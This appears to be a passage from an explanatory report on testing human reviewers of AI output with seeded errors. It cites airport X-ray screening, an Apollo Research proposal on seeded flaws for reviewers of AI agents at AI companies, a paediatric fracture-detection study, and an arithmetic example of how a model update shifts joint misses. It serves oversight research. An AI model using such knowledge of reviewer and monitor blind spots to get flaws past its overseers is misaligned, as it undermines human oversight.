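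Hidden tests are already routine for American airport screeners, who see fictitious weapons projected onto live X-ray images. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a proposal from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites this example and recommends seeded flaws for the people who review AI agents' work at leading AI companies. It found no published test of this kind at those companies, and it warns that such tests probably overstate how often reviewers catch real flaws. It proposes measuring the share of flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. To learn whether a second human adds anything, a company would also have to record each person's verdict.

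### Agreement, and updates to the AI

*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a study of brittle bone disease, found that an agreement score between radiologists rose from 0.52 to 0.74 per examination when they used the same AI. The study also had correct answers, and when most of the radiologists contradicted the AI, they were right in 76 of 86 instances. That is reassuring about the cases where they disagreed with the AI, but an audit of joint errors has to find the cases where most of them followed the AI when it was wrong, and this count leaves those out.

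An audit also goes out of date when the supplier changes the AI. Amoei and colleagues and Ghanem both call for measuring again after a significant change to the model. Suppose an update removes the 150 unconvincing errors from the earlier example and leaves the 50 convincing ones. The AI now makes a quarter as many errors. But if A and B behave as before, their joint misses fall only from 40 to 39. B repeats 82% of A's misses, up from 67%, while phi falls from 0.63 to zero because the remaining errors are all equally convincing. If the organisation reused its original 200 seeded errors, it would get the same results as before the update and miss these changes.
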